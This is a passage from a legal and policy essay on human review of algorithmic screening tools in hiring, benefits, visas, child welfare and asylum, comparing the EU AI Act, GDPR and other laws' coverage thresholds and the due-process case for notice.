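- The reviewer has time to use that information.
- The reviewer has the authority to depart from the tool, without too much paperwork or trouble with managers.
- The reviewer can open the cases that the tool removed or ranked too low.

A reviewer who lacks any of the first four is more likely to agree with the tool. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people may "rubber stamp" a prepared decision if they lack the time, context or skills to decide for themselves. People may also follow the computer to reduce their responsibility. Visa officers in Croydon had under six minutes for a green file, and sometimes needed a manager's approval to refuse it.

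The fifth part is different, because a reviewer who cannot open the removed cases may have no idea that anything is missing.

### Deference and a restricted view

Two recruiters might use System A and open only the top 50 applications. The first invites the ten highest-ranked people to interview without much thought. The second reads all 50 carefully, often disagrees with the tool, and invites people ranked 12th, 31st and 48th. Only the first recruiter defers to the tool, but neither sees the application of a suitable person ranked 300th. More training or more time per file would not help that applicant, because of the recall ceiling described earlier.

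Most legal tests concern how far the human defers to the AI. European data protection authorities expect more than a token review, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice asked how strongly the lender drew on the score. The UK's statutory test (covered in the next section) concerns human involvement in taking the decision. Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition. An agency that employed the second recruiter would have a good claim to satisfy rules like these.

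Article 22 of the GDPR can cover more cases if a court treats the ranking itself as the decision and looks at each applicant separately.

When a tool restricts which people a reviewer sees, the reviewer can correct this only if they can look for people without it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes how recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can ignore the recommended candidates and search by hand, or assess the recommendations first and search afterwards.

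### Following a biased recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when available information shows it is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied how far people follow biased advice in hiring. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who had four minutes online to pick three of five invented candidates for interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates therefore had to leave one out, and the researchers recorded whether that person was white.

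For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations picked both white candidates about half the time. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, participants picked both of them 90% of the time. When it recommended only the two candidates from the other group, participants picked both white candidates 9% of the time. At the 90% rate, a qualified white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, compared with about 55% for an equally qualified candidate from the other group.

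Wilson and colleagues also tested milder bias, based on how three real language models had ranked CVs. With this milder bias, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the tool did. Some participants called the recommendations poor, but their choices still shifted towards the candidates the tool recommended. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose against stereotype, although none of the separate comparisons was statistically significant.

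The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the recommendation as a tiebreaker without choosing a weaker candidate. A recruiter might be more likely to reject the recommendation if the tool picked someone clearly worse. Each participant also saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern of bias, though a busy recruiter may not notice one either.

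Participants could read all five CVs, so the experiment tested whether they deferred to the tool. In System A, candidates the tool rated poorly might not have appeared on the recruiter's screen.

### Overriding the tool for some people and not others

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what a person already believes about a group. In experiments on judging teachers, people showed no general tendency to trust a prediction over contrary evidence. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a human expert had made the prediction.

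*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in incarceration after courts began using the tool.

A high rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence of good review. A regulator might be reassured if visa officers in System C overruled a fifth of the green ratings, but the overrides could reflect bias if nearly all of those applicants came from two countries.

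### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns public records about a family into a score from 1 to 20. The tool labels a report "mandatory screen-in" when it predicts a very high risk that the child will enter foster care, but staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

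For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, including zeros for families that did have a history. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. They therefore avoided many errors of omission, in which a reviewer does nothing because the tool did not flag a problem.

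Staff were less successful with false alarms. Except at the highest scores, they were not clearly less likely to investigate a family whose score was too high. They investigated more than half the families wrongly labelled as mandatory investigations, although some of those families may have needed one anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still consult the original call and the raw records, which showed the history the tool had missed. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people who start with the tool might not do as well. The order of work was another advantage. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how a caseworker assessed the report and made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then saw both the recommendation and the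 tool's result.

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison using corrected data from the county.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
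| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff decisions produced a much smaller gap than an automatic policy would have, but the county never adopted such a policy. In these figures, the gap hardly changed when the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse (2026), by contrast, found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals from home. The tool's developers co-wrote earlier versions of that work.

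In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny researchers were limited to the county's existing records. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The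 team saw no score for the other households.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams could see a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

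The teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, so the benefit seems to have come from choosing different families. They did not simply choose the families with the highest scores. The tool summarised a family's history but took no account of the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved staff some searching and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family.

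These social workers had most of what meaningful involvement requires. They knew what the score predicted and what data went into it, but not why a particular child scored highly. They had information that the tool lacked, and they could ignore the score or not look at it. Staff consulted the tool only at the meeting, so it did not filter out any reports beforehand.

The evidence for the overall improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. The combined index only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046), and Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the way to combine them. The trial also shows only that staff with the tool did better than staff without it. They probably also did better than the tool would have alone, but the evidence for this comes from simulations, because the county could not legally leave the choice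 to the tool.

### Summaries that leave something out

A summary can restrict an official's view of a single file, as a ranking restricts a recruiter's view of the applicant pool. In 2024, the UK Home Office tested its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which uses a large language model to condense applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more.

In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript than those without one. This implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

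But technical specialists had read every summary before the decision-makers saw it, and had removed from the pilot the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The finding on quality therefore covers only summaries that passed this check, and does not show how officials handle bad ones. Without the check, 1,000 cases would include about 90 bad summaries at the same error rate. Keeping the check would reduce the time saved, because the 23 minutes do not include the specialists' work.

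Suppose an applicant says on page 38 of the transcript that the police detained their brother, and the summary omits it. The official could weigh everything in the summary fairly and still refuse the claim for lack of evidence that the family is at risk. The official has the authority to decide differently and can open the transcript, but has no particular reason to turn to page 38. The pilot's summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so anyone who wanted to check a point had to search the transcript for it.

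Interviewees in the pilot said the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They were in a poor position to know, because people rarely notice that a fact is missing if they have never seen it. Only 42% of the 26 survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

In *Asylum* (2025), a written answer to parliament that November, the Home Office said it planned a full rollout in the new year. In April 2026 an MP asked how it was monitoring the early use of its asylum tools. The minister, Alex Norris, replied in *Asylum* (2026) that decision-makers could not use the summary tool to decide a claim. That addresses the worry that they will defer to the tool, but it does not help an applicant if the summary leaves out important evidence.

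*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, warns that summaries may misrepresent interviews with people whose first language is not English. The group has also publicised a legal opinion on the tools, which EIN, an immigration law website, reported. The opinion's central point is that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just organising the existing evidence. This seems right. An official using an index still has to go to the transcript, but may feel no need to if given a fluent summary.

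### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these rules expect, such as catching mistaken or biased predictions. If a law permits an algorithm only when a person oversees it, the requirement makes a faulty tool look safe and lets vendors and agencies blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

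The Allegheny and Colorado studies are evidence that people can sometimes oversee a tool well. But the staff in those studies could see the raw evidence, and many offices introduce tools so that staff will spend less time on it. Green's worry about false reassurance also still applies if oversight works only sometimes, because an agency can usually comply with oversight rules without showing that its reviewers catch any errors.

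Defenders of these tools reply that people also make mistakes and discriminate without them, and there is good evidence for this. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that nobody investigated. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for risk. Only 4% of the children in the sample were Black, though. In hiring, *Better Together*, the AI interview study mentioned earlier, found that finalists chosen with the help of those interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. However, Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no significant racial preference until they saw biased recommendations, so human reviewers do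 not always start out more biased than the tool.

The reply is a strong argument against banning algorithms, which Green does not propose. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than officials, but wants agencies to justify each tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

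The Colorado trial is close to the kind of evidence Green asks for. It took 17 months and needed hospital records from the whole state, so a small benefits office could not easily run one like it. Waiting for such evidence also does harm when the tool turns out to be good, and in Colorado that harm would have included injuries to children. A smaller trial, or a temporary approval that expires if there are no results, might be a reasonable compromise.

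For AI used before a formal decision, Green's proposal for public review of the tool has an advantage over better training for reviewers. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. A public review could also examine which cases the tool removes and whether anyone ever opens them.

### Finding out what happened to screened-out cases

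Researchers can judge a screening process properly only if they learn something about the people it turned away. The hiring experiment used invented candidates, so it can show that biased advice changes who gets an interview, but not whether an employer lost a better worker.

Allegheny's records are more informative, but only about families whom staff investigated. In the group with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators arranged services for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff were right to investigate those families despite their low scores. The records do not show how many children at risk were among the reports that staff set aside, because no investigator visited those families.

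Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records, which covered every child in the trial whether or not anyone investigated their case. The teams screened out about 70% of reports, and many of those families never learned that someone had reported them. If the score had merely moved harm from investigated children to screened-out ones, the hospital records should have shown it. The records would still not include neglect that never led to a hospital visit.

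Few other offices have a record like this. A benefits office running System B could check a random sample of the claims the tool did not flag. For System A, no public record shows whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, so to find out, the employer would have to interview some of the 950 and perhaps hire a few.

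## Laws that cover tools which only support a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person has a meaningful part in the decision, unless a court treats the score itself as the decision, as in SCHUFA. Legislators who want to regulate tools that only support a decision therefore need a threshold other than "solely automated". Some laws base coverage on the tool's purpose. Others base it on how much the tool's output counts in the decision, or still use human involvement as the test but specify in more detail what the human must do.

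### The EU AI Act and the purpose of a tool

The EU AI Act treats AI systems much like other regulated products. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits and migration. High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that supply them (providers) must meet requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The organisations that use them (deployers) also have duties.

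The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for consultation in May, more than three months after the Act's deadline for final guidelines. According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a tool's purpose is on the list. An employer cannot take System A off the list by having a recruiter make the final choice, because the tool's purpose is still to rank applicants. A recruitment tool is on the list if it "appreciably influences" the process, for example by giving some applicants priority.

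The draft also gives an example very close to System B, in which a tool flags benefit applications that may contain irregularities or signs of fraud, and a case handler then takes over. The Commission considers this high-risk because the flag determines which applications face more scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. The Dutch data protection authority thought that most checks had no significant effect under Article 22, but the two positions are compatible because classification under Annex III does not depend on how badly a particular check affects a claimant.

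Another example in the draft could let offices avoid this. A tool that only says which official should assess a benefit application is not on the list. The British CARS system similarly sent complex visa applications to senior officers, and those applications took longer. A benefits office with a similar tool could say that it was only allocating work. A claimant could reply that the Commission treats prioritising benefit applications as high-risk, partly because it affects when people get their money.

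System C is also on the list, which includes tools for assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter the EU and tools that help officials examine visa applications. But the Act applies only to AI, and its preamble excludes software that simply carries out rules written entirely by people. A decision tree whose questions were all written by visa office staff might therefore be outside the Act, even if its colour ratings had the same effect as a machine-learning model's.

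### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some tools whose purpose is on the list. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, refers to systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A tool qualifies if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
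- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

In administrative law, flagging or colour-coding a case is usually a preparatory act. The European Commission defines "preparatory" much more narrowly for AI tools. A preparatory task must come before the assessment and organise material without evaluating the case, as indexing and searching do. A program that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions can qualify as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome for the claimant cannot.

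For visa files, the draft would exempt software that turns scans into text, puts documents into folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The software would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled some as less useful or assessed credibility. The exemption would therefore cover much of the clerical work around System C, but not the assignment of colours.

The draft's rules are looser for summaries. They exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, provided the case handler must first review the relevant information in the reports. This works if the handler reads the reports, although the tool then saves less time. A handler who relies on the summary to find the relevant information has the same problem as the official in the asylum example.

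A tool that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions. Systems A and B evaluate a person's suitability or the chance that their claim is wrong, and System C rates applicants by risk, so all three would normally count as profiling. The draft contrasts this with a customs tool that assesses the risk of goods from details such as route and container number. Nannini (2025), writing about recommender systems in *From Categorical to Contextual*, criticises this all-or-nothing treatment of profiling. Nannini would consider how much weight the output has, whether the outcome is reversible, how transparent the system is and how much control users have.

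Judging profiling tools case by case would be fairer to providers of harmless ones, but it would also give providers more to argue about, and each provider decides whether its own tool is exempt. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. Authorities can fine it if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules. For tools that screen people, a firm rule on profiling seems better, even if it also covers some harmless tools.

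Splitting a tool into parts should not help the provider either. Suppose a provider divides System A into a module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the vacancy and a third that sorts the results. The Commission would judge the three together if their combined output materially influenced decisions about applicants.

### Notice, explanation and the new dates

Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of such a system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role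 and the main elements of the decision.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes this right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. The article itself does not include that word, so the right should also cover decisions in which the output was one of several grounds.

But Article 86 still requires a decision. All 1,000 applicants in System A should receive notice, while the 950 whose applications nobody opened would have to show that leaving them unopened was a decision. The European Commission gives them some support by saying that an employer's omission can count as a decision about someone's terms of work, although that passage concerns people who already have a working relationship with the employer.

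Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to commentary published by AlgoSoc, anyone entitled to an explanation under the GDPR must use that right instead. An applicant who persuades a court that the ranking was an Article 22 decision would therefore rely on the GDPR.

Most of this is not yet available in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still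 developing the rest.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Anyone who asks for an explanation before then will probably be told that the right does not yet cover any system.

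The European Union's amended AI Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but private employers have no such deadline.

This grace period applies to a whole model, including copies sold after the deadline. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of System A before the deadline, a private employer could buy the same version in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties. Few vendors leave their software unchanged for years, so they and the regulators will probably argue about which updates are significant.

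### Laws that ask how much the output counts

The EU Platform Work Directive sets one of the lowest thresholds for coverage. It applies to systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Those decisions include recruitment, access to work, pay and the suspension of accounts. A worker can ask for an explanation and a human review, and only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. The directive takes effect through each member state's national law.

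Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, similarly covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment" of human decision-makers. A department must publish an assessment of the system's likely impact, and its other duties increase with that impact. The Canadian immigration department has defended Chinook by saying that it makes no decisions, but the directive also covers tools that assist them. The department would have to argue that displaying a file in a shorter form does not assist an officer's judgement.

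New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers must have the tool audited for bias and notify candidates who live in the city. The law counts screening a candidate as an employment decision, so someone whom a tool screened out does not have to point to a later rejection. But the city's rules say that a tool substantially assists a decision only in three situations:

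- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Colorado's 2024 AI law defined a "substantial factor" as an AI output that helped make an important decision and could change the outcome. A claimant would not have had to prove that the output actually changed it. The state changed the law in 2026, but the original wording shows how a legislature can avoid the arguments about exact weights that New York's rules are likely to cause.

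Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in 2025 requires US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards, including testing and an impact assessment, when an AI output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal or other significant effects. The word "actions" matters for System B because opening an investigation may be an action even if it is not a decision about the claim.

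Australian law covers a broad range of decision-support tools but imposes only a light duty on the organisations that use them. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose their use of certain computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Organisations do not have to tell individual applicants that a program was used on them.

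### Laws that ask what the human does

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the category of solely automated decisions but defines them as those taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Heavy reliance on a score is therefore relevant, but an official who relies on one may still be meaningfully involved. When such a decision is significant, the organisation must give people information and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules have applied since February 2026.

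California's privacy regulations for businesses cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as employment and lending. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, and their duties include giving notice before use. Human involvement takes a tool outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions match much of what meaningful involvement requires, but they set no minimum time for the review.

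California has separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, which cover software that merely "facilitates" human decision-making. An employer could therefore keep its tool outside the privacy regulations by having a recruiter review the results, but still be liable for any discrimination the tool causes.

### The tests applied to Systems A, B and C

The table applies the wording of six of these laws to the three systems. It leaves out the limits on which places and organisations each law covers, because the aim is to compare the thresholds.

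| Test | System A: ranked job applicants | System B: flagged benefit claims | System C: colour-rated visa files |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: purpose on the list and no exemption | Met. Ranking candidates is a listed use, and the tool profiles them. | Met. The flag selects claims for investigation, and the tool profiles claimants. | Met. The tool rates applicants' risk to help officers examine visas. |
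| Platform Work Directive: "take or support" | Met. The ranking tells the recruiter whose application to open. | Met if the check significantly affects the claimant. | Met. The colour guides the officer's checks before the visa decision. |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Met. The recruiter excludes the 950 on rank alone. | Met for the choice of whom to check, but probably not for the award. | Unclear. It depends on whether officers give the colour more weight than anything else. |
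| US federal guidance: "principal basis" | Met for the 950. The recruiter had no other basis for leaving them out. | Met if the check is an action with a significant effect. | Doubtful. Croydon's officers approved about half of the red visitor files. |
| Australia: "substantially and directly related" | Met. A low rank leads straight to exclusion. | Arguable. The flag leads to a check, which may or may not change the award. | Probably met. The colour determines how closely the officer examines the application. |
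| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Met for the 950 if leaving an application unopened counts as a decision. | Met only if the flag is itself a significant decision. | Not met if the officer properly reviews the whole file. |

System A meets nearly every test for the 950, although under the UK test they must still show that there was a decision. For System B, the answer often depends on whether the law applies to the check or the award. System C is the hardest to classify under tests based on how much weight the output carries, because a colour can make refusal much more likely without being the main reason for it.

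### Spreadsheets and token reviewers

The argument for covering tools that only support a decision is that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, notes that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. A law that covers only fully automated decisions would miss many of those risks.

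A law that covers every tool used to support a decision could apply to almost any office software. A recruiter who sorts a spreadsheet by years of experience is ranking applicants, and one who searches an inbox for "nurse" is screening them. A small employer that had to assess the impact of every such sort and search would probably ignore the law or go back to skimming paper CVs, which would not help applicants.

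Exempting products by name is not a good solution. New York's law exempts tools such as spreadsheets and databases, but only if they do not support discretionary decisions or materially affect people. That condition is sensible, since Chinook was built in Excel, but the employer still has to work out what the spreadsheet does.

A narrow threshold, by contrast, lets an employer avoid the law by adding a reviewer who changes nothing, if human involvement is enough to exempt the tool. In System A, a recruiter could glance at all 950 low-ranked applications in about eight hours, at 30 seconds each. A regulator would then have to prove that the glances were not meaningful, which is difficult without records of what the recruiter opened and how often they disagreed with the ranking.

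The AI Act's approach lets a regulator establish what a tool is for without first finding out how staff behave, but a list of uses can omit a harmful one. A reasonable compromise would apply a light duty broadly, such as a short notice whenever software ranks or filters people, and reserve testing and impact assessments for tools that determine whose case anyone examines. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues for sector-specific rules, which would also let legislators treat a search of job applications differently from a search of asylum files.

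### Redesigning System A to escape the tests

An employer that wanted to avoid the AI Act could replace the ranking with a searchable database, because the European Commission's draft exempts tools that organise the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. A recruiter with 1,000 applications could then search for "project management", read the first 50 results and stop, leaving 950 applications unread even though the employer had no ranking tool.

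The same draft treats a tool as high-risk if it takes a recruiter's criteria, finds matching profiles and produces a shortlist. The two examples are very similar. If the database lists the best matches first, it is ranking candidates and should lose the exemption. If it lists them by date, the employer has a better claim to the exemption, but a suitable person who applied late may be no better off than under System A.

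The employer could also drop AI and have its staff write a fixed points system, with ten points for a degree and five for each year of experience. That would probably take the tool outside the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

To avoid meeting New York's test, the employer could average the tool's score equally with two other marks, one for experience and one for qualifications, so that the score no longer counts for more than any other criterion. The tool could still largely determine the order of applicants. Suppose every applicant's other two marks fall between 60 and 65, while the tool's scores run from 10 to 95. Together, the other marks can move an applicant's average by at most about 3.3 points, while the tool's score can move it by more than 28. The same change might persuade a US federal agency that the score was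 no longer the "principal basis", but it would not have helped under Colorado's original wording, because the score could still alter the outcome.

The employer would add the eight hours of quick reviews to fall outside the UK and Californian tests. The reviews could help a few applicants if the recruiter occasionally reversed a rejection. California would require the recruiter to consider other relevant information as well as the score, so approving a list of 950 names should not be enough.

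The platform-work rule covers any system used to "take or support" a decision, and the Canadian government's rule covers any system that "assists or replaces" human judgment. Redesigning a tool to avoid these rules is much harder, because even a searchable database supports the recruiter's choice. Neither rule applies to other employers. In Australia, employers have little reason to redesign their tools, because adding a paragraph to the privacy policy is cheaper.

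## What people must be told, and when

An applicant in System C can learn from a privacy policy that the organisation uses software, but not that the software rated their file red. Without knowing about the rating, the applicant has no reason to send more evidence, correct a mistake or look for a lawyer. Due process therefore depends first on notice and reasons. Both are hard to require in border control, because officials there have some of the best arguments for secrecy.

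### What the visa office could tell an applicant

The office in System C could give the applicant four kinds of information:

- It uses a tool to sort applications.
- The tool rated this application red.
- The reason is that the applicant started their present job less than two years ago.
- The applicant has ten days to send a letter from their employer before an officer decides.

Telling people that the tool exists lets journalists and campaigners ask questions about it, but does little for individual applicants because they all receive the same sentence. Telling applicants which colour the tool assigned them explains a delay and lets people in similar circumstances compare how the office treated them. Giving a reason lets an applicant notice errors, such as the tool recording 2025 as the start of a job that began in 2015. A chance to respond can prevent a wrong refusal, but it works badly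 without the reason because the applicant has to guess what to send.

The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. A reason given with a refusal may help someone appeal or make a better second application, but it comes too late for someone who needed a visa to attend a wedding. It helps even less where appeals are limited, as they are for British visitor visas.

Most of the statutory notice duties described earlier require telling people about the existence of a tool or its part in a decision. Many people are not told even this. Dutch agencies, for example, do not mention risk selection in their decisions.

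### Weighing notice against its cost

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether an agency had to hold a hearing before it stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits. The Court decided that a hearing afterwards was enough. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, set out the three factors that courts have weighed since then:

1. The private interest at stake.
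2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of administering those safeguards.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which lawyers often cite in favour of less procedure, the agency wrote to Eldridge before its final decision, gave its tentative conclusion and reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. Few people sorted by software today get comparable notice and time to respond.

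An American court does this balancing only if the person has a protected interest in life, liberty or property. Someone who already receives a benefit usually has such an interest, but a foreigner applying from abroad for a first visitor visa generally does not. A US version of System C could therefore probably keep its colours secret without violating that applicant's constitutional rights.

Even when people have a protected interest, a flag may not affect it. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse nearly 40,000 people of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. In a 2023 ruling that Ho and colleagues quote, a federal appeals court accepted that the system's internal fraud findings had marked people for further review, but held that this "internal step did not deprive a claimant of property". The deprivation came months or years later, after notices and a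 chance to appeal. Ho and colleagues complain that the litigation depended on the exact wording of those notices and largely ignored how the agency had designed and supervised the system.

An office can still use the *Mathews* factors to decide how much to tell people, whether or not a court would require it. Suppose System C rates 20,000 applications red each year and officers refuse 10,000 of them, 1,000 wrongly, because the officer misunderstood something or lacked a document that the applicant could have supplied. The office sends its letters automatically, and 30% of applicants reply. An officer needs 15 minutes to read each reply, and a reply always corrects any mistake. An interview takes an hour and catches 60% of mistakes.

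| Extra procedure | Officers' time | Wrong refusals avoided | Time per refusal avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with every red rating | 1,500 hours | 300 | 5 hours |
| Letter only before a refusal | 750 hours | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| Interview before every refusal | 10,000 hours | 600 | about 17 hours |

On these assumptions, a letter before refusal is clearly worth sending. Replacing it with an interview would prevent another 300 wrong refusals at about 31 hours each, which may be too much for a holiday but not for a visit to a dying parent. The table does not show that the letter that takes the least time does nothing for the 10,000 red applicants who get their visas. Some of these visas come too late, and the applicants might have got them sooner if they had known what the officer wanted.

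The result depends heavily on the number of mistakes. If only 100 refusals were wrong, the letter before refusal would take 25 hours of officers' time for each wrong refusal avoided. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that has never measured its tool's errors cannot do this balancing, so adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. American courts have not gone that far, but the argument is a good answer to an office that calls notice too burdensome without knowing how many mistakes it makes.

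Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, draw a different lesson from *Mathews*: procedure should increase with risk. They object to rules that require the same notice, consultation and opt-outs for every use of AI in benefits, from software that turns a scanned form into text to a fully automated refusal. If many claimants opted out of a program that only checks forms for blank answers, the office would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer.

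This is sensible, and it would mean that no one has to write to people about System C's scanner. However, Martin and colleagues place software that decides the order of cases around the middle of their scale, well below software that flags claims as fraudulent. That suits unemployment claims, because an adjudicator eventually reaches each one, but for the 950 applicants in System A, the order determined the outcome.

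### Three rulings from the EU's highest court

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated the right to an effective remedy. The Court of Justice has inferred from this that people need to know the reasons for a decision. EU law does not require them to show a property interest first.

The ruling closest to System C concerns two people, R.N.N.S. and K.A., whose visa applications the Netherlands refused because Hungary had objected to one and Germany to the other. The Dutch authorities ticked the sixth of eleven boxes on a standard form, which meant that one or more member states considered the applicant a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The form did not show which state had objected or on which of these grounds.

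The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020) that the refusal must name the objecting state and the specific ground, and give the essence of the reasons where appropriate. It must also tell the applicant which authority to contact about remedies in the objecting state. Dutch judges may check that the objection concerned the right person, but only the objecting state's courts can examine whether it was justified. An applicant might therefore have to go to court in a second country to challenge the objection.

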